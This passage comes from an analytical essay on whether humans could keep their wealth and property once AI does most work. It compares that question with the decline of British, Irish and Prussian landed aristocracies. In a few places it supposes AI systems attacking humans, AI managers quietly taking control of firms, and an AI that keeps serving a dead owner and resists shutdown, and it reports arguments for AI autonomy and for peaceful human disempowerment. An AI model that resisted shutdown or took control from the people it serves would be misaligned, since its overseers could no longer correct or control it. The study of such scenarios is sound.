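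Like Bostrom and Shulman, Caplan argued that small risks would add up quickly at digital speed. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans, a thousand em generations pass in one human generation. If each em generation has a 0.1% chance of attacking the humans, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. This assumes that the risk never falls, but a long peace might strengthen the institutions that preserve it. Caplan expected the risk to rise, because ems would soon develop a separate identity and social circle. His argument is weaker if ems are divided, since some might side with the humans, as Hanson expects retired ems to do.

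### Why pensioners keep their savings

The best reply to the leverage view is that the retirees in Hanson's example, like people with severe disabilities, keep their property even though most of them have little leverage.

Part of the explanation fits the leverage view. Pensioners vote, and there are enough of them to bring down a government, so they have leverage as a group even if each has almost none. Humans outnumbered by digital minds would not have this protection unless the rules gave their votes extra weight or rival groups of AIs needed their support.

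Relatives protect people who have no power of their own. When Nazi Germany began killing disabled people in institutions, families and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the main gassing program, which had by then killed about 70,000 people. Doctors continued the killings less openly. Relatives could put political pressure on a dictatorship, but not enough to end the killings. The first ems might have human parents, spouses and friends they care about. Later copies might feel these ties less strongly, and AIs that don't come from human brains would have no human relatives.

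Workers also expect to grow old, and anyone can become disabled, so a rule that protects people who can't work acts as insurance for everyone. Assadi's case for human property depends on AIs reasoning the same way about becoming obsolete, and it doesn't require humans to have leverage.

English wives show that people without political power can even gain property rights. Under coverture, the old common-law rule, a husband acquired his wife's money and movable goods when they married. Even a wife with powerful relatives did not legally own these things, although rich fathers used trusts to keep some of a daughter's inheritance out of her husband's hands. In 1882, Parliament gave married women in England and Wales the right to own property independently, 36 years before any woman could vote in a parliamentary election. This change is hard to explain if property depends only on the owner's own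 leverage, and easier to explain if powerful people sometimes protect those they care about or expect to benefit from a general rule themselves.

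## The view that old wealth is outgrown rather than seized

A general rule or a powerful relative can keep rulers from taking a group's property, but neither makes that property grow as fast as other people's. Beren argued in a May 2024 essay that even if humans own all the world's capital when AI takes over most work, and the transition is peaceful, they could still end up with a tiny share of it. Capital here means anything other than labor that produces income, such as land, machines and companies.

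Beren's historical example is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. They then went from dominating society to playing a minor part in it within 100 to 200 years, even though factories, canals and railways needed huge investments and their capital seemed to place them well to profit. If Beren's explanation is right, a group can fall behind economically while it still governs, and losing the vote may contribute little to its decline.

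Beren offers this as an intuition and gives no figures for what landowners owned. Beren also concedes that aristocracies fell violently in many countries, and even in peaceful Britain, landowners also lost money to cheap imported grain and death duties. Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the surviving families and leaves out the much larger class that once lived on rent. Both could be right, since a family can stay far richer than its neighbors while its class loses most of its share of wealth.

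### How newcomers get ahead

Farmland was a fairly predictable asset because yields varied little and landowners knew roughly what a field was worth. Factories were riskier but could earn much more, and a successful owner could keep building them. Industrialists who began with far less money overtook the landowners. A landowner who wanted to follow them had to bear the cost of selling land and then choose between mills without knowing anything about spinning cotton.

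Beren argues that most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new companies. Today an investor can buy an index fund to own a small piece of every large public company without choosing among them, but the fund holds only companies that already exist. Many early industrialists took out a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and used its profits to buy the next. They didn't need the landowners' money, so landowners often had no stake to buy.

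The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in 2026, suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants don't control everything partly because they couldn't invest in the whole economy. If they had, he said, they would be trillionaires by now. But a very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since, and an heir who didn't invest in that part would have seen their fortune stagnate.

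Newcomers also gain whenever old owners charge them too little. Suppose a farmer can pay at most 100 a year for a field and a mill owner can pay 1,000. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors could charge the mill owner 999. If the landlord doesn't know what a mill earns, or if a neighbor offers a similar field for 110, the mill owner pays about 110 and has 890 left to invest. Beren thinks landlords could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced beyond his own needs, because everyone knew what the land would yield. Nobody knew what a factory would yield. Similarly, an AI that could keep its earnings would build up savings whenever humans underestimated what it could do with their capital.

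Beren's other mechanism is that shareholders lose control to managers. A shareholder with a stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's managers think about it all day. Shareholders can usually prevent the worst abuses, but not much more. AI managers would know more than human shareholders, work faster and perhaps coordinate better, so humans might lose control of their companies long before they lost ownership. This is more a loss of power than of wealth, because a shareholder with no influence can still receive dividends. If managers stopped paying dividends, though, that would look more like expropriation than dilution.

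### Losing share while getting richer

Even small losses add up over many rounds of investment. If the old owners lose 1% of their share in each round, they have 0.99ⁿ of it left after *n* rounds. Half is gone after about 69 rounds, and 99% after about 458. Beren doesn't say how long a round lasts, but expects rounds to be shorter when the economy grows faster.

Old owners can still grow richer while their share of the economy falls. If the economy doubles ten times, it becomes 1,024 times as large. Owners whose share fell from 100% to 1% over that period would be about ten times richer than at the start. They would be poorer only if their share fell below 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

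The old owners' share of wealth falls faster when more of the growth on their capital goes to newcomers. In the table, the old owners start with all the wealth and keep a fixed fraction of the growth on their capital. Newcomers receive the rest and keep all the growth on what they already have.

| Part of the growth that old owners keep | Their share after ten doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
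|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |
| 26% | 1% | 10 times |
| none | 0.1% | unchanged |

Beren writes that old owners can't keep control of a growing economy unless they capture 100% of the new value. That is true if growth goes on forever, but losing 1% of the growth to others would barely matter over any period most people plan for, since the economy would have to double 138 times to halve the old owners' share. The argument therefore depends on old owners losing much more than 1%. Beren thinks they do, and guesses that existing owners today capture less than half of new value. At that rate, their share would fall below 6% within ten doublings, which take about 234 years if the economy grows 3% a year and 26 years if it grows 30%.

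The last column of the table is too optimistic. It is right only if the original capital keeps its value, but a canal may be worth very little once there is a railway beside it. It also measures wealth in goods whose prices don't rise with the size of the economy. If the supply of energy were fixed and its price rose 1,024-fold, people who were ten times richer could buy only about a hundredth as much energy as before. Beren says humanity's long-run survival may depend on whether AIs compete with humans for resources such as energy.

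### Whether the loss matters

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) uses Beren's example but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Many aristocrats invested in industry and did well. Even those who didn't were often no worse off, because most of the new wealth came from growth rather than from them. Beren partly agrees, saying that it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

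Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making but nobody attacks them or steals from them. He thinks the peaceful kind need not be bad. Parents let a child grow up and become independent, perhaps even powerful, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same freedom to an AI with a similarly sophisticated mind just because it isn't biological. One of his readers replied that such an AI might have no conscious experience, in which case humans would have given up control of the future for the sake of beings that can't benefit from it.

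The historical half of Barnett's argument is stronger for individuals than for the class. An aristocrat who cared about comfort could welcome industrialization, but one who cared about his family's place in the county lost something that growth could not replace. The argument also leaves out the aristocrats who fared worst, such as the Russian landowners whose estates the peasants took after the revolution, because Barnett's definition of a peaceful transition excludes them. His reading therefore shows that dilution can be harmless if nothing worse happens, but not what keeps a shrinking group safe from something worse. Barnett's answer to that question resembles Assadi's, which is that AIs that can pursue their goals legally have less reason to fight.

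### If the newcomers are themselves property

Trammell and Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century* on December 29, 2025. They expect existing owners to gain a larger share of wealth, at least if they are rich and patient. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

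Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Workers can use only so many machines, so as owners accumulate more, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Wages rise, and the growth of old fortunes slows. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income. But if machines can do all the work, owners can add machines without needing more workers, and nearly all income eventually goes to owners.

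New companies have also held old fortunes back. Founders and early employees keep a large part of a company's early growth, so the biggest new fortunes don't all go to the biggest existing investors. Beren thinks this process ruined the aristocrats' position. Trammell and Patel expect it to end when entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An AI that founded a brilliant company would make money for its owner. Trammell and Patel also mention the aristocracy as a class that lost its wealth and power to a middle class that valued experimentation, thrift and hard work, but in a fully automated economy, nobody could overtake a rich family by working hard.

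Most people who own assets today would gain little from this. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half's wealth is largely housing, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefiting from automation. Its owner would be rather like a landowner in 1800, holding the main asset of the old economy.

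*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that owners' relative wealth would change less. As *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes the argument, everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so relative fortunes would stay the same. Trammell and Patel think the gap between large and small investors would widen, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Beren expects the difficulty of investing in new firms to hurt old owners in general, but if Trammell and Patel are right, it would mostly hurt the small ones.

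Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observes in an essay on machine intelligence and capital that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, and that the distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting effects. If he is right, the past is a poor guide to how much that later distribution will matter.

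### Whether AIs come to own capital

The two sides disagree about who gets what an AI earns. If the AI belongs to a human, its earnings do too, and humanity's share stays at 100% however unequally humans divide it. If the AI keeps its earnings, it is a newcomer in Beren's sense. Mowshowitz calls Trammell and Patel's conclusion basic math given their premises, but one of their unstated premises is that humans remain the main holders of capital.

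The right to own property might not be enough for AIs to catch up with human owners. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that other groups gained on the aristocrats by earning wages. AIs might not be able to do the same if copying AIs drove their wages down to the cost of running them, as Shulman and Bostrom describe. Low AI wages would then protect human owners' share of wealth.

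Barnett replied that freed slaves had also started with almost nothing and gained some independence through paid work. He added that early AIs might earn more than their running costs, because labor is scarce compared with capital today, and that regulation could limit their numbers. But the example of freed slaves fits poorly with the view that newcomers overtake old owners, because the plantation system long outlasted slavery in the American South.

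AIs could also catch up by saving more. In Patel's interview, Trammell argued that whoever never tires of accumulating will save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. Patel expects competition to favor AIs, or firms containing them, that save this way. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, earn 30% a year and reinvest all of it, while humans spend enough of their returns that their wealth grows 25% a year. The AIs would own half of all wealth after about 117 years, even if humans lost none of theirs.

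Beren's comparison would be much less apt if AIs were loyal. One reader of the essay noted that it would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the land had also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. But an AI could be loyal and still end up in charge of its owner's money. In Barnett's example, an AI serves a billionaire who then dies. It might keep pursuing what it thinks he wanted and resist anyone who tried to shut it down. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to make more use of trusts that limit what their heirs can spend. If an AI managed such a trust, the fortune would legally belong to humans, but no living human would control it.

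Beren's remedy is to prevent the emergence of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. This would protect humanity's share, but Beren also warns that independent AIs would have a clear incentive to unite against humans who confiscated everything they earned. Assadi wants AIs to own property partly to remove that incentive, but his proposal would let humanity's share begin to be diluted.

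## Landed aristocracies under mass suffrage in Britain, Ireland and Prussia

Beren's essay uses the landed aristocracy as its example of a class that growth left behind. Landowners in Britain, Ireland and Prussia all became a tiny minority of the electorate, but their property fared very differently. British landowners paid heavy taxes and sold a lot of land at market prices. Irish landlords sold to their tenants, and the state borrowed money to finance the sales. Prussian landowners kept their estates through a revolution but lost them 27 years later under a foreign army.

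### What British landowners had to lose

In the 1861 census only 30,766 people described themselves as landed proprietors, and radicals such as John Stuart Mill used the figure to attack the landowners' monopoly. Hyder recounts in *The Case for Land Nationalisation*, a campaigner's book, that Lord Derby thought the true number was about ten times higher and called for an official count. The count, which the government published in 1874, listed more than 900,000 landholders in England, but most owned less than an acre.

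The landowner John Bateman used the count to compile a directory of large estates. In *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century*, the historian F. M. L. Thompson (1990) cites Bateman's figure of 1,688 people with more than 3,000 acres each in England and Wales. Together they owned about two-fifths of the land. Estates of over 10,000 acres alone covered a quarter of England, according to the economic historian Eric Jones.

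These families also dominated both houses of Parliament, but they lost this formal power in stages. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to most working men in towns, the secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and the Reform Act of 1884 gave the vote to most working men in the countryside. The House of Lords could still veto any law.

### Cheap grain

The first big blow came from American wheat. The price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894, and farm rents followed. Rents on the Holkham estate in Norfolk fell by 45%, and even then the estate had trouble finding tenants. By the early twentieth century, the price of farmland had fallen by almost two-thirds, adjusted for inflation.

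Nobody took anything from the landowners here, but politics played a part. Germany put a tariff on imported grain in 1879, which protected the Prussian estates. Britain did not, partly because urban voters wanted cheap bread. This makes it hard to separate the effects of democracy on British landowners from those of economic growth. But landowners still held most of the seats in the cabinet that rejected a tariff, and Parliament had abolished the grain duties in 1846, long before most men could vote.

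### The taxes

In 1894 a Liberal government introduced estate duty, a tax on what people left at death, with a top rate of 8% on estates above £1 million. David Lloyd George's 1909 budget targeted land more directly. It included higher death duties, an extra tax on large incomes and a 20% tax on increases in land value that the owner had done nothing to bring about.

The Lords rejected the budget, which no House of Lords had done for more than two centuries. The Liberals stayed in office after an election in January 1910 and passed the budget that April. The Parliament Act of 1911 then ended the Lords' power to block tax bills and limited them to delaying most other bills for about two years. The peers accepted the act only because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

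The landowners had therefore given up their veto in a fight over new land taxes that turned out not to matter much. These taxes cost more to collect than they raised, and Parliament repealed them in 1920, when Lloyd George was prime minister. Death duties mattered far more. The table converts their top rates into a yearly charge, assuming that an owner dies every thirty years and the whole estate is taxed at the top rate.

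| Top rate of death duty | When it applied | Equivalent yearly charge on the estate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | from 1894 | 0.3% |
| 20% | by the First World War | 0.7% |
| 40% | from 1919 | 1.7% |
| 65% | by 1941 | 3.4% |
| 80% | by 1950 | 5.2% |

Thompson estimated that land yielded about 3% a year in the 1920s. At that yield, an heir who saved all the rent could recover the cost of a 40% death duty before the next death, but not that of a 65% duty. But the top rates applied only to the largest fortunes, farmland was later taxed less than other property, and owners could avoid the duty by giving property away long enough before they died.

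The ninth Duke of Marlborough wrote to The Times in 1919 that the heirs of great landowners could not carry on under the 40% death duty. Seventy years later, as Thompson points out, his grandson still lived in Blenheim Palace and was among the 200 richest people in Britain. The estate had 11,500 acres, about half its size in the 1880s. The ninth duke's marriage to Consuelo Vanderbilt, heiress to an American railroad fortune, had helped save it.

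It is also unclear how much the wider vote contributed to the rise in death duties. By 1894 most men had been able to vote for a decade, and the top rate was still only 8%. It doubled from 20% to 40% just after the First World War. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that countries taxed the rich heavily after the war to compensate everyone else for their sacrifices. But Britain also nearly tripled its electorate in 1918, so the timing fits either explanation.

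### Did a quarter of England change hands?

In 1921 the Estates Gazette, a property journal, announced that a quarter of England had been sold in four years. Thompson repeated the figure in his 1963 history of landed society, and it became the standard evidence for the aristocracy's collapse. *England Changing Hands* (2016), a conference paper, puts the claimed sales at six to eight million acres and notes that, if the figure is right, this was the largest transfer of land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries.

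John Beckett and Michael Turner disputed the scale of the sales in a 2007 article. The acreages don't quite fit the claim either, since six to eight million acres is only 16% to 21% of England and Wales, and only the upper figure comes to a quarter of England alone. There was no official count to settle the matter. In March 1928 the minister of agriculture told Parliament that he had no information on how much farmland had been sold since 1920 (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 March 1928 vol 215 c11*).

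Many large sales took place. In March 1920 the Duke of Rutland sold 13,300 acres around Belvoir Castle in 640 lots. Goadby Marwood History, a local history site, attributes the sale to old building debts, lower farm income and higher taxes. The buyers were often the people already farming the land. A 1919 report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, describes estates going in small lots to tenant farmers and to munitions workers who had saved money during the war. According to Papers Past's *Great Estates Changing Hands*, the Earl of Berkeley sold his London estate in Mayfair to Sir Marcus Samuel, the founder of the Shell oil company.

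However, selling land did not necessarily make an owner poorer. Thompson found that securities yielded 7% to 8% in the 1920s, so an owner who sold £100,000 of land could raise his income from £3,000 to at least £7,000. Some of the extra income was compensation for risk, and dividends presumably fell after the crash of 1929. Thompson later described the sales as a kind of "self-liquidation" that made landowners harder for reformers to target. Campaigning against an aristocrat with shares in many companies is much harder than campaigning against one who owns a whole village.

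Landowners had also founded a pressure group in 1907, later called the Country Landowners Association. *England Changing Hands* describes it as an important participant in debates with the government over farming. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts roughly this kind of investment in de facto power, though negotiating over farm policy is much weaker influence than capturing a democracy.

### How rich the peers remained

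David Cannadine wrote in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) that the landowners were a "failing and fragmenting class" from the late 1870s to the late 1930s, though he acknowledged that a few of the grandest families stayed extraordinarily rich. Much of the evidence for this view comes from letters, newspapers and the accounts of particular estates, so it is hard to tell how typical the ruined families were.

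Probate records, which give the value of what a person left at death, allow a more systematic test. W. D. Rubinstein used them in *Men of Property* (1981) to count the millionaires and half-millionaires who died between 1809 and 1939. He found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich until about 1880. But he didn't correct for inflation, and a half-millionaire of 1850 was much richer than a millionaire of 1950. He estimated the value of the land itself by extrapolating from Bateman's figures for only the 29 richest landowning peers.

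*A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) covers many more people. It finds probate values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. These 3,074 peers left an average of £11.9 million in 2018 pounds. The average for a single year ranged from £1.45 million in 1971 to £70.5 million in 2016, when the sixth Duke of Westminster died. The median was at least £1 million in every decade.

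Peers became poorer for a time, and not just relative to other people. *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who analyzed these records, reports that peers' mean wealth in today's money fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. Dilution alone cannot explain this loss of about three-quarters of their purchasing power.

Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, found signs that peers' wealth began to recover in the 1980s after an earlier fall in real terms. By the end of the period, peers were again leaving as much, adjusted for inflation, as in Victorian times. Their relative position was still far lower because the economy had grown so much.

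Other rich people saw a similar decline. Using 60 million English death and probate records, Cummins found in *Where Is the Middle Class?* that the richest 1%'s share of wealth fell from 73% in 1892 to 20% in 1992. *A Reconsideration* found that a 10% fall in the average wealth of the richest 1% was associated with a fall of about 10% in the wealth peers left at death. In most years, peers were still several times richer than the average member of the top 1%.

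Bond and Morton found that peers with titles created after 1884, many of them businessmen, began much richer than peers with older titles but lost more, until the two groups were about equally wealthy. This weakens Beren's explanation that aristocrats were slow to move into the assets that were growing. If that were the main reason, titled businessmen should have done much better than titled landowners. Bond and Morton attribute most of the decline to postwar politics and taxes.

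*A Reconsideration* also finds that peers who inherited their titles from 1920 onwards, after the top rate of death duty had doubled, left nearly £10 million less on average than the earlier trend would imply. Some of this shortfall is probably due to avoidance. Once the study allows for the falling share of the richest 1%, the tax rate when a peer inherited no longer predicts how much he left, but the rate when he died still does. One would expect this if peers were hiding wealth before they died. Cummins has estimated elsewhere that the richest 1% have hidden about 35% of their wealth at inheritance since 1920.

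But these studies have a serious gap because they leave out settled land, which the current owner couldn't freely dispose of under family arrangements. Most of the great estates were held this way. Both studies find no fall in peers' wealth during the farm depression, but their figures largely omit land, the asset that lost two-thirds of its price. Income from settled land did add to what peers left at death, so a long slump should have shown up eventually. It is still quite possible that the families lost a lot before 1914 that probate doesn't record.

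Clark and Cummins followed families rather than titles, tracing people with rare surnames through probate records from 1858 to 2012. They estimate that the elasticity of wealth between one generation and the next was 0.70 to 0.75 and hardly changed over the period. At 0.725, a family with 100 times the average wealth can expect to have about 28 times the average after one generation, 11 times after two and 2.5 times after five. Britain extended the vote from a minority of men to all adults in those years, but the wealth of rich families moved towards the average at about the same rate throughout. The estimate is for rich families in general, most of which never had a title.

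### Farmland, city land and shares

The average covers both families who owned only farmland and families who also owned other assets, and the two groups fared very differently. Cannadine thought the richest survived because they had assets that were easier to sell at a good price, and from the 1880s they put the proceeds into a wide range of shares. The Grosvenors, the Duke of Westminster's family, owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia, where rents depended on demand for London property rather than the price of wheat.

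Landowners with coal under their land did well until the state bought them out. They collected a royalty on each ton that mining companies dug, and in 1938 a government dominated by Conservatives compulsorily purchased all such rights for £66.45 million. The owners thought the rights were worth much more, but they received money they could invest elsewhere when coal was about to decline.

Landowners sometimes exaggerated how dependent they were on farming. In 1910 the Conservative politician Walter Long complained in The Times that landowners like him, with no other sources of income, were being forced to sell. Thompson calls this "mendacious". Long was a director of the Great Western Railway, chaired a brewery company and owned property in Canada.

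Families whose only wealth was farmland did badly for half a century from the 1870s, and those forced by debts or death duties to sell in the 1920s or 1930s sold near the bottom of the market. Those who could keep their land did surprisingly well, as its value rose at least sixfold after inflation between the 1930s and the 1970s. Selling was therefore a mistake for many of those who did it in 1930, though it had clearly been right in 1880. According to Beckett, half of large landowners in 1980 still had all or a substantial part of the core estate that their family had owned a century earlier.

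Democratic governments never broke up the English estates. *The Failure of Land Reform in Twentieth-Century England* argues that private property had triumphed by the end of the century because the state had failed to tax and control the market in land. According to the New Statesman, private individuals may still own about 60% of English land, roughly their share of British land in the 1970s. That figure includes ordinary farmers and homeowners, so it doesn't measure what the old families own.

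### Buying out the Irish landlords

Irish landlords had far more hostile neighbors. Many were Protestants descended from English settlers, and most of their tenants were Catholics who considered the land stolen. From 1879 tenants organized rent strikes and boycotts. After the 1884 reform act gave many of them the vote, nationalists won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats in Parliament.

Irish landlords first lost income to regulation. From 1881 special courts could set a fair rent for fifteen years at a time, and they cut rents by roughly a fifth in the first round and about another fifth in the second. A landlord who had collected £100 in 1880 might be getting £64 twenty years later. Farm prices had also fallen, so rents would have dropped somewhat even without the courts.

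Parliament had also begun lending tenants the money to buy their farms. The biggest of these schemes was the Wyndham Act of 1903, named after George Wyndham, the British minister responsible for Ireland. Centenaries Timeline's *14th August 1903* traces it to a conference the year before, at which representatives of landlords and tenants worked out terms.

The state paid the landlord in cash, and the tenant repaid the state over 68½ years, at 3.25% of the price each year. Suppose a farm's rent was £100 a year. *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the average price as 22 years' rent, which would be £2,200. The tenant then paid the state £71.50 a year and eventually owned the farm. If the landlord sold his whole tenanted estate, the Treasury added a 12% bonus, which brought his total for the farm to £2,464. He no longer had to collect rent from tenants who hated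 him, and he needed to earn only about 4% a year on the money to replace that rent.

Landlords and tenants could both gain from a sale because the state borrowed much more cheaply than either of them. At a price of 22 years' rent, the annual rent was 4.5% of the price, but tenants repaid the government only 3.25% a year, made up of 2.75% interest and 0.5% to pay off the loan. The *Irish Land Act 1903* in effect set a minimum and a maximum price. The state would approve a loan without further questions about the price if the repayments were 10% to 30% below a recently fixed rent, or 20% to 40% below an older one. On a recently fixed rent of £100, for example, repayments of £70 to £90 a year meant a price of about £2,154 to £2,769, or roughly 21.5 to 27.5 years' rent.

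The government raised the cash to pay landlords by selling stock, which fell in value after 1903, and taxpayers covered the shortfall. If £100 of stock fetched only £85, the government had to issue nearly £118 of it to pay a landlord £100. A further act in 1909 paid landlords in stock instead of cash, so they bore the risk of a fall in its price, and sales slowed. Even so, nearly nine million acres changed hands between 1903 and 1920, more than two-fifths of Ireland.

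The landlords were paid because the Irish majority did not set the terms. Nationalists held only about an eighth of the seats in the House of Commons, while landlords had relatives and allies in the Conservative government and a veto in the Lords. The government also hoped that contented farmers would stop asking for Home Rule, meaning a parliament of their own. Tenants accepted the deal because buying cost less than continuing to pay rent. They also had leverage, because their strikes had made Irish land miserable to own.

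Cash on the day of sale also removed the landlords' commitment problem, because the British Treasury took on the risk that the tenants or a future Irish government would stop paying during the 68 years of repayments. In 1932 the Irish government under Éamon de Valera stopped handing over the tenants' repayments, but landlords who had sold under Wyndham's act lost nothing. Britain retaliated with tariffs on Irish cattle and settled in 1938 for a single payment of £10 million.

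Irish landlords who had not sold their land before independence in 1922 did worse than those who had. Fighters burned more than 200 country houses between 1920 and 1923. The new state's Land Act of 1923 forced the remaining landlords to sell their tenanted land at lower prices and accept payment in bonds, though Britain guaranteed the bonds. According to the preface of a directory of Irish gentry, quoted by Thompson, only a few small estates survived by 1958, but enough of the old families remained to form their own society, as cut off from power as the old nobility in France.

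### The Junkers after 1918

The Junkers, the landed nobility of Prussia east of the Elbe, had kept much more power than British peers. Until 1918, Prussia divided its voters into three classes according to how much tax they paid and gave each class the same weight, so a few rich men counted for as much as the mass of the poor. Junkers also supplied a large share of the army's officers.

The revolution of November 1918 removed the emperor and gave every adult an equal vote, but it hardly touched the estates. The Social Democrats who took over faced hunger and revolts on the left, and they needed the estates' grain and the officers' help. The constitution of 1919 abolished the nobility's legal privileges but required appropriate compensation for expropriation unless a national law provided otherwise. Another law allowed public bodies to buy up to a third of the land on large estates for settlers,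 but they bought far less.

Ten years after the revolution, the Junkers still had nearly all their land. Inflation had wiped out their old mortgages, but they had borrowed again and grain prices were falling, so governments gave them subsidies. In 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's cabinet planned to settle smallholders on bankrupt estates. Landowners complained to President Hindenburg, who owned a Prussian estate himself, and he forced Brüning out that May, partly because of the plan. Few British dukes could have hoped for that much political influence by then.

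### The princes' referendum

The property of the former ruling families was at greater risk. Much of it had been confiscated in the revolution, but its ownership was still unsettled, and courts were siding with the princes. In 1926 Communists and Social Democrats forced a referendum on taking all of it without compensation and using it for war invalids, the unemployed and other people in need.

About 14.5 million people voted for the proposal on June 20 and fewer than 600,000 voted against it, but it failed. The government treated it as a change to the constitution, so it needed the support of half of all registered voters, or nearly 20 million. Opponents stayed home, so in the villages of the east a landowner could see who was in favor by watching who went to vote.

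Opponents also warned that other people's houses and farms would be taken after the princes' property. This is Assadi's argument about Alaska, used in a real campaign. It evidently persuaded many people, but it failed with millions of others, including voters for moderate parties who had lost their savings in the inflation and saw no reason to treat princes better. We can't tell from the result how many people this fear kept from voting, because the boycott also included monarchists, people under pressure from landlords and people who never voted.

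Prussia then settled with the Hohenzollerns, its former royal family. In October 1926 its parliament approved a treaty that divided their property between the family and the state. The treaty was vague about some of the art, and the two sides were still arguing about those pieces in 2025.

### Seizure in 1945

In 1945 the Soviet Union occupied the land between the Elbe and the new Polish border. According to *Hohenzollern*, a report for the broadcaster DW (Dege 2025), it regarded the Junkers as class enemies and a pillar of Nazism. The authorities there took every private estate of more than 100 hectares, along with the farms of leading Nazis, and paid nothing. Farther east, Poland and the Soviet Union took the land and expelled the Germans. The Junkers had lost everything that protected them in 1918. The army no longer existed, and the new rulers did not depend on German voters or lenders.

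The authorities gave much of the land to farm laborers and refugees, in plots of a few hectares. East Germany then pressed nearly all of its farmers into collectives between 1952 and 1960. As in Russia after 1917, people who had gained from the first seizure lost control of the land in the next one.

The 1990 reunification treaty left the seizures of the 1945 land reform in place. A 1994 law offered former owners limited compensation, unless they or the relatives they had inherited the claim from had "significantly aided" the Nazis. The Hohenzollerns sought compensation under this law and spent years in dispute over whether the last crown prince had given such aid. He had publicly supported Hitler in the 1932 presidential election, but historians disagree about how much difference he made. The head of the family, Georg Friedrich, dropped the compensation claims in 2023.

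The dispute over the art took two more years to settle. In May 2025 the federal culture commissioner (BKM), the other public owners and the Hohenzollern family signed the *Rahmenvertrag Stiftung Hohenzollernscher Kunstbesitz*. Under this contract, the disputed objects go into a new foundation and the family withdraws its pending applications in Berlin and Brandenburg. The contract took effect on June 13, 2025, according to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Vermögensauseinandersetzung mit dem Haus Hohenzollern nach fast 100 Jahren endgültig beigelegt* (2025).

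The agreement favoured the public side. The Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *SPK Board of Trustees approves agreement* (2025) lists 2,999 objects that the museum body is handing to the family. Of these, 2,122 are coins it has duplicates of, and most of the others are items such as fans and boxes. The public side holds six of the nine seats on the new foundation's council, which first met in February 2026, as BKM's *Stiftung Hohenzollernscher Kunstbesitz nimmt die Arbeit auf* (2026) reports. The family still owns other property, including a share of its ancestral castle in southwest Germany, which the Soviet army never reached.

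### Fear, leverage and growth in the three cases

The table compares the three groups, counting the years from 1911 in Britain, when the Lords lost their veto, from 1922 in southern Ireland and from 1918 in Prussia.

| | Britain | Ireland | Prussia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained power | mass electorate | nationalist majority | mass electorate, then Soviet occupiers |
| Old owners' leverage | party allies, ability to sell and reinvest | allies in London | army, grain, the president; none by 1945 |
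| How rulers touched their property | death duties | rent cuts, then compulsory purchase | little until seizure in 1945 |
| After ten years | smaller estates, large fortunes | mostly money instead of land | estates intact but in debt |
| After two generations | poorer, still among the rich | a few small estates | no estates in the east |

Prussia fits the leverage view best. The Junkers kept their land while the army and the president backed them, and lost it when they had neither. But Prussia is a poor test of any single cause, because defeat and Soviet occupation changed so much else in 1945. Ireland also fits, if we add that leverage helps owners most when they use it to sell before it runs out. Britain is harder to explain this way. Peers lost their veto in 1911, but no later government took their estates, even when it had a majority large enough to do so.

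Assadi's view explains more of the British record. The tax aimed at landowners failed, while the death duties that did most of the damage to their wealth also applied to brewers and shipowners. Seizing the dukes' land would have alarmed every other owner, including the tenant farmers who had just bought their land. Heavy taxes on all the rich took a great deal of the dukes' money without singling them out, so other owners were not left wondering who would be next. That fear did not protect landowners in East Germany, where the new rulers meant to do away with large private owners altogether.

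Growth did reduce the landowners' importance, as Beren says, and cheap American grain hurt them before any heavy tax did. Growth works best as an explanation of the peers' position today, when they are about as rich as their Victorian ancestors in a country many times richer. It doesn't explain the period in between, when their wealth fell in absolute terms, along with that of the businessmen who were supposed to be overtaking them.

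## White settlers after independence in Algeria, Kenya, Zimbabwe and South Africa

Like the Irish landlords, white settlers in Africa owed their presence to a conquest, and many of their neighbors considered the land stolen. British dukes, by contrast, belonged to the same nation as the voters who taxed them. The settlers gave up power in Algeria, Kenya, Zimbabwe and South Africa between 1962 and 1994, and each time negotiators made a written promise about property. The promise failed within months in Algeria and after twenty years in Zimbabwe, but in South Africa it has lasted more than thirty years. Many of Kenya's settlers never had to rely on theirs, because Britain helped pay to buy them out.

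### Algeria's abandoned property

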